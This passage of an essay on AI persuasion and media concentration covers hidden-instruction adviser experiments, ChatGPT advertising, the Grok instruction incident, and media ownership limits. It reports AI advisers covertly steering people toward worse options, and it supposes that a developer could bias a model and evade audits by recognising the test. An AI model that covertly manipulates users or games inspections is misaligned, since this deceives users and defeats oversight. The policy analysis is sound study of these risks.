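A shift of 1 point could still decide a close vote. Suppose a referendum would pass by 50.4% to 49.6%, and half of the voters use the same assistant. If the assistant moved 1% of them from yes to no, the referendum would fail by 49.9% to 50.1%. But voters would also hear arguments from many other sources, so the effect might be smaller than in the experiment.

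Covert steering works much better when someone asks for advice on the decision the buyer wants to influence. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues had 233 people consult an AI adviser on problems such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Some of the advisers had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, and they increased the share of people who preferred one by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal problems. Even so, 76% to 87% of the people they misled called them helpful.

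A household in the water town is therefore fairly safe from the firm's arguments about water when it asks its assistant about holiday plans, but much less safe when it asks whether $20,000 is a fair price for its share.

There is still little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Campaigns used AI to text American voters before the 2026 midterms, sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no sign that the large effects in experiments have carried over to real politics. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve.

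### Ads in AI assistants

OpenAI began selling advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers then grew from 20,000 to more than 100,000 by late October. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts ChatGPT's audience at over 1.2 billion people a week. At the August rate, advertisers' combined spending was less than $1 a year per weekly user, so one AI-rich buyer could match it.

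*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a language model infers what the user wants from the conversation so far, and an auction helps decide which sponsored items appear. A user may have spent twenty minutes explaining a problem to ChatGPT, whereas a search query is usually only a few words long.

OpenAI says it labels ads in ChatGPT, keeps them out of emotionally sensitive conversations and doesn't let them influence its answers, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). If so, advertisers can buy space beside an answer but not influence over it. When the company announced the ads in January 2026, it also said they wouldn't appear near discussions of politics.

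Outsiders would struggle to check that an AI assistant's answers are independent of advertisers. The answers vary from one user to the next, and the developer could train the model to favour its best customers long before any auction takes place. An inspector could ask the assistant the same 10,000 questions before and after a company starts advertising and compare how often it recommends that company. This would catch a crude bias, unless the developer recognised the test.

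Since 1960, American law has required radio stations to announce when they have been paid to play a song. Labels on AI need to be equally specific. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested warnings on 60 British policy issues and found that a plain label did little. Telling people that the chatbot meant to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. A buyer who has paid for a secret recommendation won't volunteer such a warning, so hidden placement also needs a ban and inspections.

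### Buying the outlet

The owner of a media outlet can change what people see without paying for each advertisement. In *Local News and National Politics* (2019), Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain examined transcripts from 743 American television stations in 2017, when the conservative company Sinclair bought a group of local stations. They compared the stations Sinclair bought with others in the same places, before and after the sale. The stations Sinclair bought increased their coverage of national politics by about a quarter, reduced their coverage of local politics, and moved to the right. They also lost a few viewers, which suggests that Sinclair wasn't simply giving viewers what they wanted.

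The comparison with other stations in the same places makes it unlikely that local events caused the change, but the study doesn't show how viewers then voted. In *The Fox News Effect*, Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan (2007) compared American towns that had Fox News on cable by 2000 with similar towns that didn't. They estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. The effect is small, but the Republican candidate won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes.

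Media outlets are cheap relative to AI wealth. Jeff Bezos bought The Washington Post for $250 million in 2013. Anthropic now takes in that much about every 27 hours, at its October rate. In 2025 Bezos announced that the paper's opinion pages would defend personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to others. Elon Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and later combined it with his AI company, xAI, which gave him control of both a major news source and an assistant that many of its users consulted.

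In May 2025 that assistant, Grok, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Users noticed quickly because the answers were so odd. They would have been much less likely to notice a change that made Grok's answers slightly favour one side of a tax debate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies behind the most persuasive models could gain power even if everybody had equal access to the models, because the companies can decide which positions their models argue for.

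Existing ownership limits mostly concern newspapers and television. In the United States, one company's television stations may not reach more than 39% of households, although the regulator counts only half the households within reach of a UHF station, the most common kind. In Britain, a group with 20% of national newspaper sales may not own more than 20% of the main commercial television network. In 2024, after a bid for The Telegraph with money from Abu Dhabi, Britain also barred foreign states from owning newspapers. A year later, it loosened the rule to allow stakes of up to 15%.

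Germany bases its limit on audience share. A company whose channels attract 30% of all television viewing counts as having too much power over opinion. In 2006, the newspaper publisher Axel Springer wanted to buy a large television group. A media commission converted Springer's newspaper readership into an equivalent amount of viewing, calculated a total of 42%, and opposed the deal. Springer gave up, but German courts later ruled the refusal unlawful. A limit that covers several media needs a formula for combining them written into the law, or it may not survive a legal challenge.

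The economist Andrea Prat proposes one in *Media Power* (2018). It divides each person's attention among the news sources that person uses, then averages across the population. Suppose that in the water town all 1,000 households use the firm's AI assistant for news. It is the only source for 400 of them, one of two for another 300, and one of four for the rest. Its share of attention is:

*(400 × 1 + 300 × ½ + 300 × ¼) ÷ 1,000 = 62.5%*

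A local newspaper reaching 600 households could have an attention share of only 22.5% if all its readers also used other sources. This measure identifies people who hear from only one owner, whom a simple count of readers would miss. But it requires surveys of how people get their news, and it counts a glance at a headline much the same as an hour of conversation.

### Which sale most needs a limit

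Ownership of media outlets most needs a limit, because an owner gets reach and placement without having to buy them again. An advertisement is visible, it stops when the buyer stops paying, and opponents can reply if they can find the money and a free slot. For reach, it is probably enough to make buyers disclose that they paid and to keep any one of them from taking most of the slots before a vote. A ban on political advertising like Britain's is reasonable for a medium with few slots and free airtime for all parties, but it restricts a lot of harmless speech to prevent an effect that may be small.

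Secret payments for an assistant's recommendations should be banned outright. Users gain nothing from advice that someone has secretly bought, and the free speech objection is weak because sponsors could still advertise openly. But a ban wouldn't stop the assistant's owner from changing its answers, since the owner can do that without paying anyone.

Limits on ownership also have drawbacks. A struggling newspaper may have only one willing buyer, and a rich owner may save reporters' jobs. A government could also use its power over media sales to punish critics. A limit based on attention share, with the threshold written into law and a right of appeal to the courts, would leave officials less discretion than a general public-interest test. It would let an AI-rich buyer rescue a small newspaper but stop a company that already ran a town's main AI assistant from buying the only paper that might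 criticise it.

A limit on purchases can't restrain a company whose assistant became dominant because people chose it. OpenAI built ChatGPT's audience without buying a media outlet. Rules would need to forbid such a company from secretly steering users towards its own interests, and let inspectors examine the model's instructions and training.
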